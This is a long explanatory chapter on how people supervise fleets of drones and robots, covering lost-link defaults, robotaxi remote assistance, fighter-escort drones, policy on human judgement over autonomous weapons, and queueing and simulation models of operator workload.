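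Alternatively, before the flight, the leader could mark the clearings where drones may descend. This takes a few minutes and is done only once, but nobody then checks a clearing just before a drone descends into it, and a rescue helicopter may have landed there since. The crew could let drones use marked clearings without further approval until an aircraft enters the valley, then require approval for each descent.

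*GURU* describes a more general way to divide authority. Learned models propose actions, and a separate rules engine checks every consequential one against hard limits and can block it. A person sets the limits, approves consequential actions and can override the system. The check has to be separate because a learned model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions. The idea builds on the older Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a more capable but unverified one nears the edge of its safe range. *GURU* comes from a company that builds such systems, and its teams of aircraft were simulated, but the division is still useful for drafting. For each order, the document should name who or what may propose it, which limit can block it, and who, if anyone, may lift that limit in flight. In the valley, software might propose a lower pass, a minimum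 distance from power lines might block it, and nobody could lift that limit until the drone was back on the ground.

Transfers and stops need more detail than they usually get. During a transfer, two people can each think the other is controlling drone 5, so the person handing it over keeps control until the receiver accepts. "Stop" is ambiguous for a flying machine. If six drones over a wood all land where they are, the field hand may have trouble finding them. The entry should therefore define stopping as, for example, holding position and then returning in order of remaining battery.

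### A lost link on a delivery flight

Suppose a depot has six delivery drones in the air under one operator, with a second operator, a supervisor and a field hand on shift. Drone 2 is taking a parcel to a garden 6 kilometres away at 15 metres a second. It is 4 kilometres out, with 20 minutes of battery left, when its radio link fails. The figures here are invented, and a real depot would set them from test flights.

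Once the link has gone, neither side can tell the other what it is doing. The drone and the ground station therefore follow the same timetable, which each counts from the last message that the other acknowledged. (Without acknowledgements, a link that failed in one direction could leave the drone flying normally while the ground station treated it as lost.)

| Time since contact | What the drone does by default | What the ground station does | What people do |
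|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Keeps to its route and tries its backup radio | Turns the symbol hollow and moves it along the planned route | Nothing |
| 15 s | Flies on to the next approved waiting point, at most 40 s away | Sounds an alert and lists the drone's next steps with clock times | The operator acknowledges and closes the route to new flights |
| 30 s | The same | Passes an unanswered alert to the second operator | The second operator takes it |
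| 55 s at the latest | Waits there for two minutes | Shows the waiting point | The operator checks the other links; the supervisor warns other airspace users |
| 60 s | The same | Blocks all launches if nobody has answered | Anyone at the depot fetches an operator |
| 2 min 55 s at the latest | Flies home by an approved return route | Shows the latest arrival time | The field hand clears a pad |
| 8 min 17 s at the latest | Arrives and lands within a minute | Shows the pad as reserved | The field hand confirms that it is down |
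| 10 min | Should be on the ground | Marks the planned route as a search area | If nobody has seen it, the supervisor reports it missing |

The drone keeps flying when it first loses contact, because short dropouts are common and hovering would drain the battery and block the route. It waits before going home in case the link comes back. The waiting points should be places where test flights found a strong signal, since a drone waiting in a radio shadow will probably stay out of contact.

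The arrival time is based on the worst case. In the first 15 seconds the drone covers 225 metres, and the next waiting point may be 600 metres further on, so it could be 4,825 metres from the depot when it turns back. At 15 metres a second, the return flight takes 322 seconds. The drone has at least 1,025 seconds of battery left when it leaves the waiting point, and it needs 682: 322 for the journey, 60 for landing and 300 in reserve. If it had less than 682, it would go to the nearest approved landing site instead.

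If the link returns, drone 2 reports its position and battery but continues its current step until the operator gives an order. Every command expires after five seconds, so that an order to descend sent while the drone was over the garden can't take effect minutes later above a road.

The default also depends on the phase of flight. Just after take-off, the drone should land back on its pad. At the garden, the one decision the depot reserves for a person is whether the ground is clear for the drone to lower the parcel on its line. If the link fails before anyone answers, the drone keeps the parcel and leaves. If the link fails with the parcel halfway down, the drone winds the parcel back up. The line might snag on a fence, so the drone needs a tension sensor and a way to release the line.

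A failed radio mast could cut off all six drones at once. If they reached the depot at the same time and each took a minute to land on a single pad, the last would wait five minutes, which is its entire battery reserve. A second pad would reduce the wait to two minutes. The rule about radio links therefore determines how many pads the depot builds and how many people it needs to clear them.

### Delivery drones, robotaxis and fighter escorts

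In the United States, each delivery company must get its own permission for one person to fly several drones. Part 107, the ordinary rules for small drones, allows this only with a waiver.

In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a general framework for routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight. It is not yet in force. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the final rule had been under White House review since July and was due on 7 December. Under the proposal, an operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation and a flight coordinator would oversee individual flights, so a company could not simply reuse its old list of pilots' duties.

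The proposed rule would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Drone 2 is flying home with nobody able to steer it, and the pilot of a light aircraft could have the duty to yield but not see a drone that size. According to Ryan, the Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. A delivery company should therefore require its drones to detect and avoid other aircraft without a link to the operator, whatever right of way the final rule gives them.

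Robotaxi companies have the easiest default, since a car can usually stop, and this lets one person serve far more vehicles. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for roughly every 43 cars. Some cars are parked or charging, so each assistant serves fewer than that on the road. Waymo's assistants only advise the car, whereas Tesla said in its letter that its remote operators can also drive a car directly, at low speed and as a last resort. Remote driving requires a faster link, and an operator who is driving one car can't help any others.

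A ratio of 43 cars per assistant means little unless we know how often each car requests help. Suppose every car sends two requests an hour and each takes 30 seconds to answer. Each assistant then has about 43 minutes of work per hour, just over the 70 per cent limit. If a power cut hits a city with a third of the cars, and those cars start sending six requests an hour, the work rises to about 71 minutes per hour and the queue grows until power returns. These rates are invented, but they show how a problem in one city, like the San Francisco power cut that caused Waymo's backlog, can delay answers to cars elsewhere if they share the same assistants. A concept of operations should include Zoox's measures for relieving busy staff and the queue length that triggers each one.

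Drones that fly with fighter aircraft leave the operator the least time, because the operator is also flying a fighter. The US Air Force calls them Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), and two designs are in production. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports proposals for three to eight drones per crewed fighter, but writes that it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage. F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control the drones from the air.

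If flying the fighter takes half of the pilot's time, a 70 per cent limit leaves 20 per cent for drones, or 12 seconds a minute. That gives each drone 4 seconds a minute if there are three and 1.5 if there are eight, while a valley drone needs more than 8. The exact split will vary with the mission, but a pilot with eight drones clearly can't supervise them nearly as closely as a rescuer does.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, made a similar point at a conference on 1 December 2026, saying the service could "risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He gave the example of a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use, and said he wanted pilots to face a small set of intuitive decisions. Work on the controls has so far concentrated on touchscreen tablets in the cockpit. *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command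 demo* (Singsit, 2026) describes one used in a demonstration in which an F-35 commanded an MQ-20 drone. Pilots need to be able to send orders from the cockpit, but it is harder to work out what they should do when several drones report back during a fight.

A simpler screen can't solve that alone, so the concept of operations also has to specify what the drones do when the pilot stops attending to them, for instance while evading a missile. They can't pull over like a robotaxi or wait over a field. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to exchange control of drones in flight, so another pilot could take over. But that pilot is probably in the same fight, so the drones also need a default behavior for when nobody accepts the transfer.

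### Putting software between the commander and the vehicles

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme aims to let one service member with no special training command a group of drones by text or voice. According to Breaking Defense (2026), each military drone now typically needs at least one trained operator.

The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a competition on 13 January, with awards of up to $100 million, for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch input into instructions for many kinds of vehicle. Companies compete in a series of short rounds and drop out if they fail one. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is one of the sponsors, wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. He also wanted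 the person, whom he called "the ethical decision maker", to always understand what the system is doing and why.

Donovan's four items make a good template for an order. The leader in the valley might say "Search the gully for the hikers, stay above 40 metres, finish by dark, and check the hut first." But if fog settles at 30 metres, no drone can see the ground from 40. The drones must then either fly lower or stop searching, and the order doesn't specify which. The software could guess, or ask a commander who may be busy. Planners can settle this in advance by ranking the constraints in the concept of operations and naming those that only a person may relax.

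Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports a department announcement of 19 November that the programme had moved forward. A Navy SEAL who works on it said it was building capabilities that cut operators' workload. The department will publish the results when the challenge ends, so there are no public figures yet on how many vehicles one person managed or how often the software misinterpreted an order. Bainbridge's last irony gives some reason to doubt the aim of doing without special training, since an untrained soldier may be able to send out ten vehicles but not know what to do when three stop responding.

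Ukrainian units already use a narrower form of group control to carry supplies to the front. As InternetUA's *Групове керування дронами* (2026) explains, the operator marks a destination on a digital map and the software plots a route for each drone. The drones take off one after another, fly without satellite navigation and avoid each other. The operator sees all the drones on one screen, can switch between them, and needs to fly them by hand only in the final stage.

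This division gives the operator the part of the flight where a person probably adds most, because the drop point may have changed since the last delivery. It also makes the launch interval important. Suppose the final stage takes three minutes by hand. If five drones leave four minutes apart, the operator finishes with each one before the next arrives. If they leave two minutes apart, the fifth waits four minutes near the front line, where somebody may shoot it down. The operator could handle more drones on the same route if they left less often, but supplies would arrive more slowly.

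The Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first regular users, doubled the number of loads it delivered by drone within a month. That figure comes from a regional recruitment office, which has a reason to report good news, and more drones or better weather may have contributed to the increase. But it describes routine use in a war, which the demonstrations of fighter escorts do not.

### Who decides to use force

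When a drone's mission ends in an explosion rather than a parcel delivery, choosing which decisions to reserve for a person becomes a moral and legal question as well as a practical one.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called DoDD 3000.09, sets US policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not cover unarmed vehicles, so it would not apply to a supply drone or to the valley search. Its central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the directive sorts weapons mainly by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous one can select and engage targets without further intervention. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions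 Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also distinguishes the two by who selects the target.

US policy does not require a person to approve each attack, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although many people believe that the directive does. "Appropriate" judgement could mean approving every shot, or approving in advance a type of target, an area and a period of time. Some of the directive's other provisions read much like entries in a concept of operations. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask for further input. Its interface must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

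Those who want a person to approve each attack argue that software may not recognise a surrender or a school, that a fault can repeat in every copy of a weapon at once, and that somebody must be answerable for a death. Others call for human control without requiring approval of each attack. At talks in Geneva that ended in March 2026, several states wanted a binding requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). That wording could permit a system that operates for an hour within narrow limits. In its dispute with the Pentagon, the AI company Anthropic objected to weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement.

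The opposing argument is that approval at machine speed becomes a formality. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses made this point to Congress on 16 September. If software identifies and recommends targets faster than people can examine them, a person may approve every strike without controlling any of them. Suppose a proper check takes one minute and the software proposes a target every 10 seconds. A single approver can check one proposal in six, or spend 10 seconds on each and trust the software for the rest of the check. Remote staff can also get a simple question wrong without the pressure of combat, as the Waymo agent did about the school bus in Austin.

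The witnesses were warning that approval alone is too weak a safeguard. Others draw the opposite conclusion, that requiring approval wastes time and people should exercise control earlier, when they test the weapon and set its limits. The disagreement is partly about whether the pace of proposals is fixed, and a commander can slow it down. If each check takes one minute and an approver is busy for at most 70 per cent of the time, one approver can handle 42 proposals an hour. The software could hold any beyond that, and by default there would be no strike if nobody answered. This rule is reasonable for planned attacks on buildings but poor for a ship facing a salvo of missiles, where the crew may die if nothing is done. The directive reflects this difference by exempting certain supervised defences against such attacks from the senior review that it requires for other autonomous weapons.

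Approval of the final step also doesn't cover the software that chose what the approver sees. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. An approver who sees one recommended target, with no alternatives or contrary evidence, decides much less than the word "approve" suggests. The same is true of an image reviewer in the valley who never sees the pictures the software discarded, though the consequence there is a missed hiker.

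The 2023 wording of the US directive may no longer be the latest. CSIS notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The 90 days ran out in early September. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking how the department would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

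Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January Pentagon memo on AI had already "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. That probably overstates the memo's effect on the directive, which the Congressional Research Service still described as US policy in late March. The concern about where policy is heading is easier to support, because the January instructions prioritised rapid adoption and told vendors to accept any lawful use of their models.

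Congress may put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law without defining it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a defence bill that would require human judgement and ultimate human responsibility while endorsing autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without such judgement but does not specify what it would look like. Allies use similarly open wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, argues that definitions can't solve the problem and that engineers should build human control into the weapons.

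Engineers can't design to a word like "appropriate", so whoever writes the concept of operations has to turn it into rules for a particular crew and mission. For an armed drone escorting a fighter, the rules might allow it to fire only at a target that the pilot has personally selected, inside an area marked before take-off, and within 60 seconds of the selection. If the link fails, the drone would discard the selection and hold its fire. If the pilot hands control of the drone to another pilot, that pilot would have to select the target again.

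## Modelling how a crew performs against the clock

When a valley drone loses its position, the crew has 30 seconds to answer before it climbs. Designers need to know how often somebody will answer in time, and a model of the crew can estimate this before anybody flies. Answering the drone is a time-critical task, meaning that its value falls or disappears if it isn't done by a deadline.

### What the model has to contain

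A model starts with the events that need an operator's attention. Some happen whatever the crew does, such as smoke drifting across the valley. Others depend on earlier events. For example, a drone waiting for an operator to assess one picture can't send a second. Operators also create work for themselves by redirecting drones that haven't signalled for help. *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme's 2009 MIT doctoral thesis, includes all three kinds of event. A model that left out the work operators create for themselves would underestimate how busy they are.

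The model needs a service time for each event, which is how long a person takes to deal with it, and any deadline. It also needs a rule for which job the operator takes next. In the earlier example of the drone drifting towards a power line, changing the order of three jobs was enough to save the drone.

The hardest part to model is how people's speed changes with their load. With seven of the valley drones, a call waits 32 seconds on average. If a busy operator slows from 20 to 24 seconds per call, the average wait rises to 47 seconds. Nehme represents the effect of load as an extra delay before the operator notices a problem. The delay is shortest at moderate loads and grows when the operator is nearly idle or nearly saturated.

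### Four kinds of model

Queueing formulas, like the one used earlier for a single operator, need only a few averages and an assumption about how the times vary. They take seconds to calculate and show why waits grow. But they soon become too hard to solve if some calls have priority, drones affect one another or the operator tires.

Discrete-event simulation handles those complications by stepping from one event to the next. For the valley, the program would draw a random time for each drone's next call and jump to the earliest. If the operator is free, it draws a service time and schedules the end of the job; otherwise the call joins the queue. After thousands of simulated missions, the designer can count how many calls missed their deadlines. But the simulation needs a realistic spread of times for every kind of event, usually from logs of people doing the work.

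Task-network tools model the person in more detail. The designer breaks a job into steps, gives each a time and a workload, and specifies which step follows which. IMPRINT, a tool for assessing people and equipment in military missions, works this way. Adams and DeLoach (2012), in *Human-Robot Teams Informed by Human Performance Moderator Functions*, used it to model an untrained volunteer sorting casualties at a contaminated site, guided by either a robot at the scene or a human responder outside. The volunteer first checks whether a casualty is breathing. If so, the volunteer counts the breaths, and more than 30 a minute means the casualty needs immediate care. If the casualty is not breathing, the volunteer tries to open the airway. Each branch leads to different steps, so the network predicts how long a casualty takes and how the load on the volunteer rises and falls.

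Adams and DeLoach compared such models with real teams and found that IMPRINT predicted workload well whether the partner was a person or a robot. In a second task, in which the partners made decisions together, it also predicted reaction times well for people with a human partner, but people with a robot partner reacted much more slowly than predicted. The researchers used these results to build a new reaction-time component, which must be tested on other people before it can be considered predictive. Designers who borrow times from all-human crews may therefore underestimate how long people take to respond when working with a robot, even if their model predicts workload well.

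Agent-based and cognitive models give each crew member separate rules. In an agent-based model, one simulated operator might help a colleague whose queue has grown while another ignores it, and the crew's performance depends on those choices. A cognitive model represents the steps one person takes to do a task, such as searching a screen, remembering a rule and moving a hand. Both can represent behaviour that other kinds of model leave out, but the modeller has to justify every rule.

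| Kind | What it represents well | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queueing formula | Waiting and overload | Average times and how they vary | Few rules, and people who never change |
| Discrete-event simulation | Deadlines, priorities, events that trigger others | Spread of times for each event, and how people choose | Needs logs from a similar system |
| Task network | Steps within a job, and overlapping demands | Task analysis, with a time and load for each step | Its standard times may not fit work with robots |
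| Agent-based or cognitive | Adaptation, teamwork, thought processes | Evidence for each rule, often from separate experiments | Many settings that are hard to check |

These kinds of model overlap, since a discrete-event simulation can take its service times from a cognitive model. Quantities such as trust can also drift over a whole mission, and Andrew Clare's trust-and-workload model represents this drift as continuous change.

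All these models estimate what will probably happen in the situations they are run on. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) contrasts them with formal models, which can prove that a property holds in every situation the model allows. A designer might use a formal model to prove that a drone always has exactly one controller during a transfer. The proof would not show how long the transfer takes, and it would hold only if people followed the modelled procedure.

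### A small model with a deadline

The earlier queue, with exponential times of 120 and 20 seconds, gave only an average wait. That isn't enough to check a deadline, because a call that waits five seconds doesn't make up for one that waits a minute. Suppose the operator takes calls in order of arrival and must begin to answer each one within 30 seconds.

With seven robots per operator, a robot that calls can have at most six others ahead of it. The same rule as before gives the weights for zero to six others being out of action: 1, 1, 0.833, 0.556, 0.278, 0.093 and 0.015, which add up to 3.775. Dividing each weight by this total gives the probability of that number being out of action.

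If k robots are ahead, the operator must finish k jobs before reaching the new call. An operator who works without a break finishes 1.5 jobs in 30 seconds on average, and with exponential times the actual number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of finishing none is 22 per cent, of finishing at most one 56 per cent, and of finishing at most two 81 per cent. So

chance of missing the deadline = sum over k of (chance that k are ahead) × (chance of finishing fewer than k jobs in 30 seconds).

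| Robots ahead | Chance of this with 7 robots | Chance of this with 4 robots | Chance that the call then misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5% | 59.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 26.5% | 29.5% | 22% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 9.8% | 56% |
| 3 | 14.7% | 1.6% | 81% |
| 4 | 7.4% | – | 93% |
| 5 | 2.5% | – | 98% |
| 6 | 0.4% | – | Nearly 100% |
| All calls that miss | 40% | 13% | |

With five robots, 21 per cent of calls are missed, and with six, 30 per cent are. The deadline can therefore limit the number of robots more strictly than the operator's workload does. A crew that could accept one missed call in ten could run only three robots, even though its operator would be busy just 41 per cent of the time. The crew could instead let urgent calls jump the queue, as the valley's position alerts do, or lengthen the time a robot can safely wait.

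### Two operators and 14 robots

Suppose the service now has two operators and 14 robots. If each operator handles a fixed set of seven, for 22 per cent of the time one operator is idle while a robot waits for the other, which can't happen in a pooled crew.

The calculation changes in one place. With n robots out of action, the other 14 − n produce calls as before, but two operators clear calls twice as fast as one whenever at least two robots need help:

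P(n + 1) = P(n) × (14 − n) × 20 ÷ 120 ÷ (operators at work when n + 1 robots are out of action).

The last number is 1 when only one robot is out of action and 2 otherwise. Working through all 15 states gives a 6.2 per cent chance that no robot needs help and a 14.5 per cent chance that exactly one does. On average, 2 − (2 × 0.062) − 0.145 = 1.73 operators are busy. Together they finish a job every 11.6 seconds, so a round of 14 robots takes about 162 seconds. Subtracting 120 seconds of work and 20 of help leaves an average wait of 22 seconds, compared with 32 when each operator has a fixed set of robots. The share of calls that miss the 30-second deadline falls from 40 to 29 per cent.

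The gain in output is smaller. An average of 10.4 robots are working at any moment, up from 9.8. Operators are busy 87 per cent of the time, up from 81, because robots that get help sooner call again sooner.

This calculation leaves out the time an operator needs to catch up on an unfamiliar robot. If that adds 2.8 seconds to the average call, the two operators together finish a job every 12.5 seconds, and a full round takes 174.6 seconds. Subtracting 120 seconds of work and 22.8 of help leaves a wait of 31.8 seconds, which cancels the whole gain. The effect is this large because the operators are close to saturation, and each extra second delays every robot in the queue.

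The break-even point is lower by other measures. A robot's total time out of action, which includes the longer interaction, returns to its old value when each call takes 2.2 seconds longer. The share of missed deadlines returns to its old value at about 2.1 extra seconds.

These figures are averages over all calls. If operators take calls at random, about half will come from a robot that the same operator handled last time, so each real takeover could add about 5.6 seconds before cancelling the reduction in waiting time. If pooling also made operators spend another eight per cent of their time talking, as it did for Gao's pairs, and they stopped work to talk, that would add nearly two seconds per call, most of the average allowance.

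The model therefore predicts that, with seven robots per operator, pooling shortens the average wait only if it adds less than about 3 seconds to the average call, which an experiment could test. It also predicts that less heavily loaded crews can tolerate slower takeovers. With four robots per operator, pooling cuts the average wait from 11 seconds to 5, and it would have to add more than 7 seconds to the average call to cancel that gain. Both predictions assume that operators work at the same speed however busy they are, which is the assumption most likely to fail when they are busy 87 per cent of the time.

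### Forecasting from logs of real operators

The times in the small model are invented. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme used times measured from people doing a task and tried to forecast how the same task would go with better equipment.

The participants controlled two, four, six or eight ground vehicles and had eight minutes to collect objects from a simulated building. The building then blew up, destroying any vehicle still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles lost. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something in a camera image.

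Sixteen people used a basic version of the system with all four team sizes. The researchers cut the session logs into short samples of four kinds: what a vehicle did while it had the operator's attention, what it did when left alone, how long the operator took to turn to another vehicle, and which vehicle the operator chose. The program simulates a mission by joining these samples together. It matches them by the vehicle's state, of which the method distinguishes 22, and by mission time, because people behave differently when the building is about to explode. For example, when a simulated vehicle is waiting to pick up an object in the sixth minute, the program draws a sample from a vehicle that was in the same state at about the same time.

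After the researchers tuned three settings to fit the data, the average of 5,000 simulated missions closely matched the number of objects people had collected. The simulations slightly overestimated vehicle losses for teams of six and eight. However, the researchers built a separate model for each team size, so the match does not show that the method can forecast the effect of adding vehicles. People collected more objects with each increase in team size up to six vehicles, but not significantly more with eight. They also lost more vehicles as teams grew. A project report with the same title, *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008), describes an earlier stage in which similar measures gave "reasonably good" predictions for teams with vehicles added or removed.

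The report also partly explains why large teams lost vehicles. With eight vehicles, the average operator sent more than six into the building in the first minute, although performance peaked at four to six. In the last minute, operators rushed to set new routes to get vehicles out, often too late. Operators could have left two vehicles parked outside, and some did. A model whose operator always uses the best number of vehicles would therefore have failed to predict some of the losses.

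The real forecasts concerned two improvements. The first was a vision aid that marked two possible cities on the map and was right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. A separate trial showed that it saved about five seconds per search, so Crandall and colleagues shortened the city searches in their samples to match. The second was more autonomy: an idle vehicle chose its own destination and set off after 15 seconds unless the operator objected. For this, they replaced stretches in which a vehicle had stood idle with stretches in which one had a destination. The model forecast these increases in score:

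| Improvement | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | 6 vehicles | 8 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision aid | 15% | 21% | 16% | 26% |
| More autonomy | 4% | 10% | 18% | 23% |
| Both | 16% | 33% | 41% | 59% |
| Both, if each lost vehicle costs two points | 9% | 24% | 27% | 36% |

The researchers then compared the forecasts with results from another 48 people, 16 using each improvement alone and 16 using both. Counting objects and losses separately for each team size gives 24 forecasts, of which 22 fell within the 95 per cent confidence intervals around people's averages. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because only the two improvements together significantly increased the number of objects collected. For either improvement alone, a forecast of no change might have passed many of the same checks. The researchers had also multiplied each forecast by the ratio of observed to simulated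 performance in the basic version, which removed the errors they already knew about.

The model's errors are more informative. It predicted that more autonomy would reduce losses in teams of two vehicles, but losses rose. Crandall and colleagues suggest that operators may have overtrusted the vehicles, though they had no evidence for this. With both improvements, the model predicted too many objects and too few losses at every team size. Each forecast changed only the equipment and kept the operator's behaviour the same. The results are consistent with people adapting to the equipment in ways that reduced its benefit.

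### The MIT simulation and its follow-up experiment

Nehme built a discrete-event simulation for teams of mixed vehicles, such as aircraft with underwater vehicles. In an online test, 74 people each spent ten minutes supervising five simulated vehicles of one, two or three types. They steered vehicles away from threats, sent them to new areas and searched camera pictures for objects. The people supervising five identical aircraft were the busiest, and their pictures waited longest to be searched.

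In the simulation of that team, queueing accounted for 72 per cent of the average wait, and operators not noticing that a vehicle had arrived accounted for the other 28 per cent. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, by contrast, unnoticed problems had caused most of the waiting. The simulation also tested remedies one at a time. Halving the time for a picture search cut the queueing by 71 per cent, removing one aircraft cut it by 40 per cent, and having operators search pictures before planning new routes cut it by 32 per cent. A faster search helped most but would be the hardest to achieve, because somebody would have to build software to help people find the object.

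Removing an aircraft was easier to test. Nehme asked the simulation for the team size that best balanced objects found against waiting, with slightly more weight on objects, and it recommended four aircraft instead of five. It forecast that the average wait would fall by about 30 per cent, at the cost of one or two objects. Fourteen new people then supervised four aircraft, and Nehme compared them with the earlier group:

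| Change after removing one aircraft | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a picture search | −11.9 s | −19.7 s |
| Share of time the operator was busy | −8.6 points | −5.3 points |
| Objects correctly found | −1.6 | +1.5 |

Waiting time and busy time both fell significantly, and the forecasts lay within the confidence intervals for those changes. The model also forecast a fall in the number of objects, but the number rose. The increase was not significant, but the reported statistics imply a confidence interval from about −0.9 to +3.9, which excludes the forecast. Nehme nonetheless concludes that the experiment confirmed the model's accuracy. The experiment confirmed the advice to remove an aircraft and suggested that doing so would not reduce the number of objects, but it did not confirm the model's account of how waiting time affects operators' results.

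The simulation results also favoured adding an aircraft to the most varied team. The predicted changes were about two more objects and a wait about 9 seconds longer. With 17 new people, the observed increases were close to this, at 1.5 objects and 9.4 seconds, although neither quite reached statistical significance.

Unequal job lengths can increase waits even when the operator's total work stays the same. Nehme simulated three vehicles whose picture searches took 28 seconds on average, then made one vehicle's searches longer and another's shorter by the same amount. Waits hardly changed until the difference exceeded 40 per cent (searches of 17, 28 and 39 seconds). Beyond that, both the average wait and its variability increased.

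This happens because a call arriving at a random moment is more likely to land in the middle of a long job than a short one. If every job lasts exactly 28 seconds, the job in progress has an average of 14 seconds left. With jobs of 17, 28 and 39 seconds, the average rises only to 15.4 seconds. With the most extreme split, in which one vehicle needs no time and another needs 56 seconds, it is 23.3 seconds. The effect therefore grows slowly at first and then faster, so 40 per cent is better read as the point where it became visible in this simulation than as a general limit. Nobody tested that figure on people. In the valley, the effect is another reason to have a separate image reviewer, so that a stuck drone doesn't wait behind a long picture check.

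### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can match an experiment because its errors happen to cancel. Nehme found a case of this when using data from the team with two types of vehicle to predict results for the team with three. The predicted wait was accurate. But people took 27.6 seconds to search a picture, not the 24.4 seconds carried over from the other team, which should have made the predicted wait too short. They also more often searched pictures before planning new routes, which should have made it too long. A designer who checked only the wait would have trusted the model, and might then have used it to choose an alert or a search aid that changed only the task order or only the search time, so that the errors no longer cancelled.

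A model can also include information from the results it is meant to predict. *A Discrete Event Simulation Model For Unstructured Supervisory Control Of Unmanned Vehicles* (McDonald, 2010) extended the MIT approach to two operators and 24 search robots, which the operators either shared or divided equally. The data came from an experiment by Michael Lewis and colleagues with 60 pairs of students. The simulated numbers of victims found and missed fell within the confidence intervals in all four conditions. With self-steering robots, for example, crews that shared the robots found an average of 15.2 victims in the simulation and 15.9 in the experiment.

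The experiment had not recorded when victims came into view, however, so McDonald estimated those times from 15 video recordings of one condition. For robots that needed manual routes, he assumed that 25 per cent fewer victims appeared, because people had found 25 per cent fewer. This assumption made it almost certain that the model would find fewer victims in that condition. The arrival times matter because, in his own sensitivity test, a 5 per cent error in them changed the results by about 4 per cent. The comparison between shared and divided robots is a fairer test, but the experiment showed no significant difference in the number of victims found, so there was little for the model to predict.

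Nehme's curve for the effect of load on noticing has a similar weakness. Adding it made the simulation fit an older experiment better, but he had chosen the curve's height to minimise the error on that experiment. In the new test, response times to threats supported the curve's prediction of longer delays at high load. The curve also predicts longer delays at low load, but there one team showed longer delays and another showed shorter ones. A designer therefore has little reason to trust the model's forecasts for a crew that spends most of its time watching reliable robots.

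For predicting missed deadlines, the spread of waiting times matters more than the average. Nehme's simulated waits varied less from person to person than the real ones did, because every simulated operator chose tasks by the same rule and noticed problems equally fast at a given load. Suppose half of a service's operators average 15 seconds to answer and the other half average 45. A model in which everyone averages 30 seconds has the correct mean but would give the wrong share of missed calls for either group. Designers should therefore compare the longest waits in the model with those in the logs.

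Predictions are also more sensitive to some inputs than to others. When Nehme made the average search time 20 per cent too long, the predicted waits were off by about 25 per cent, while the same error in the time between arrivals had less effect. Arrival times mattered more in McDonald's model because his operators had short jobs and time to spare. A busy crew should therefore concentrate on timing interactions, and a lightly loaded one on recording when events occur.

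### Predicting how long an action takes

A cognitive model that could predict service times from a screen's design would save designers from timing people on every new version. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, tried this for digital control rooms in nuclear power plants. Their model draws on ACT-R, an established computer model of human thought, and adds up the time it takes to search the screen, think, move the cursor and interact with the system.

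It needs three measurements of the screen for each step. The first is how much the target stands out, calculated as one divided by the number of visible items. The second is the share of pairs of items with confusingly similar names, and the third is how far the cursor must travel as a fraction of the longest possible distance. A crowded map would make a drone operator search for longer, and labels such as "Drone 4 hold" and "Drone 4 home" would add thinking time.

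Students and experienced operators read printed procedures and checked the values on a simulated control panel. Xiao and colleagues grouped the steps by difficulty and fitted the model separately to students and operators. On held-back data, its predictions were off by an average of 3.17 seconds. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.664, which corresponds to about 44 per cent of the variation in times. Since the held-back data came from the same control room, the test does not show how the model would perform on a different kind of screen.

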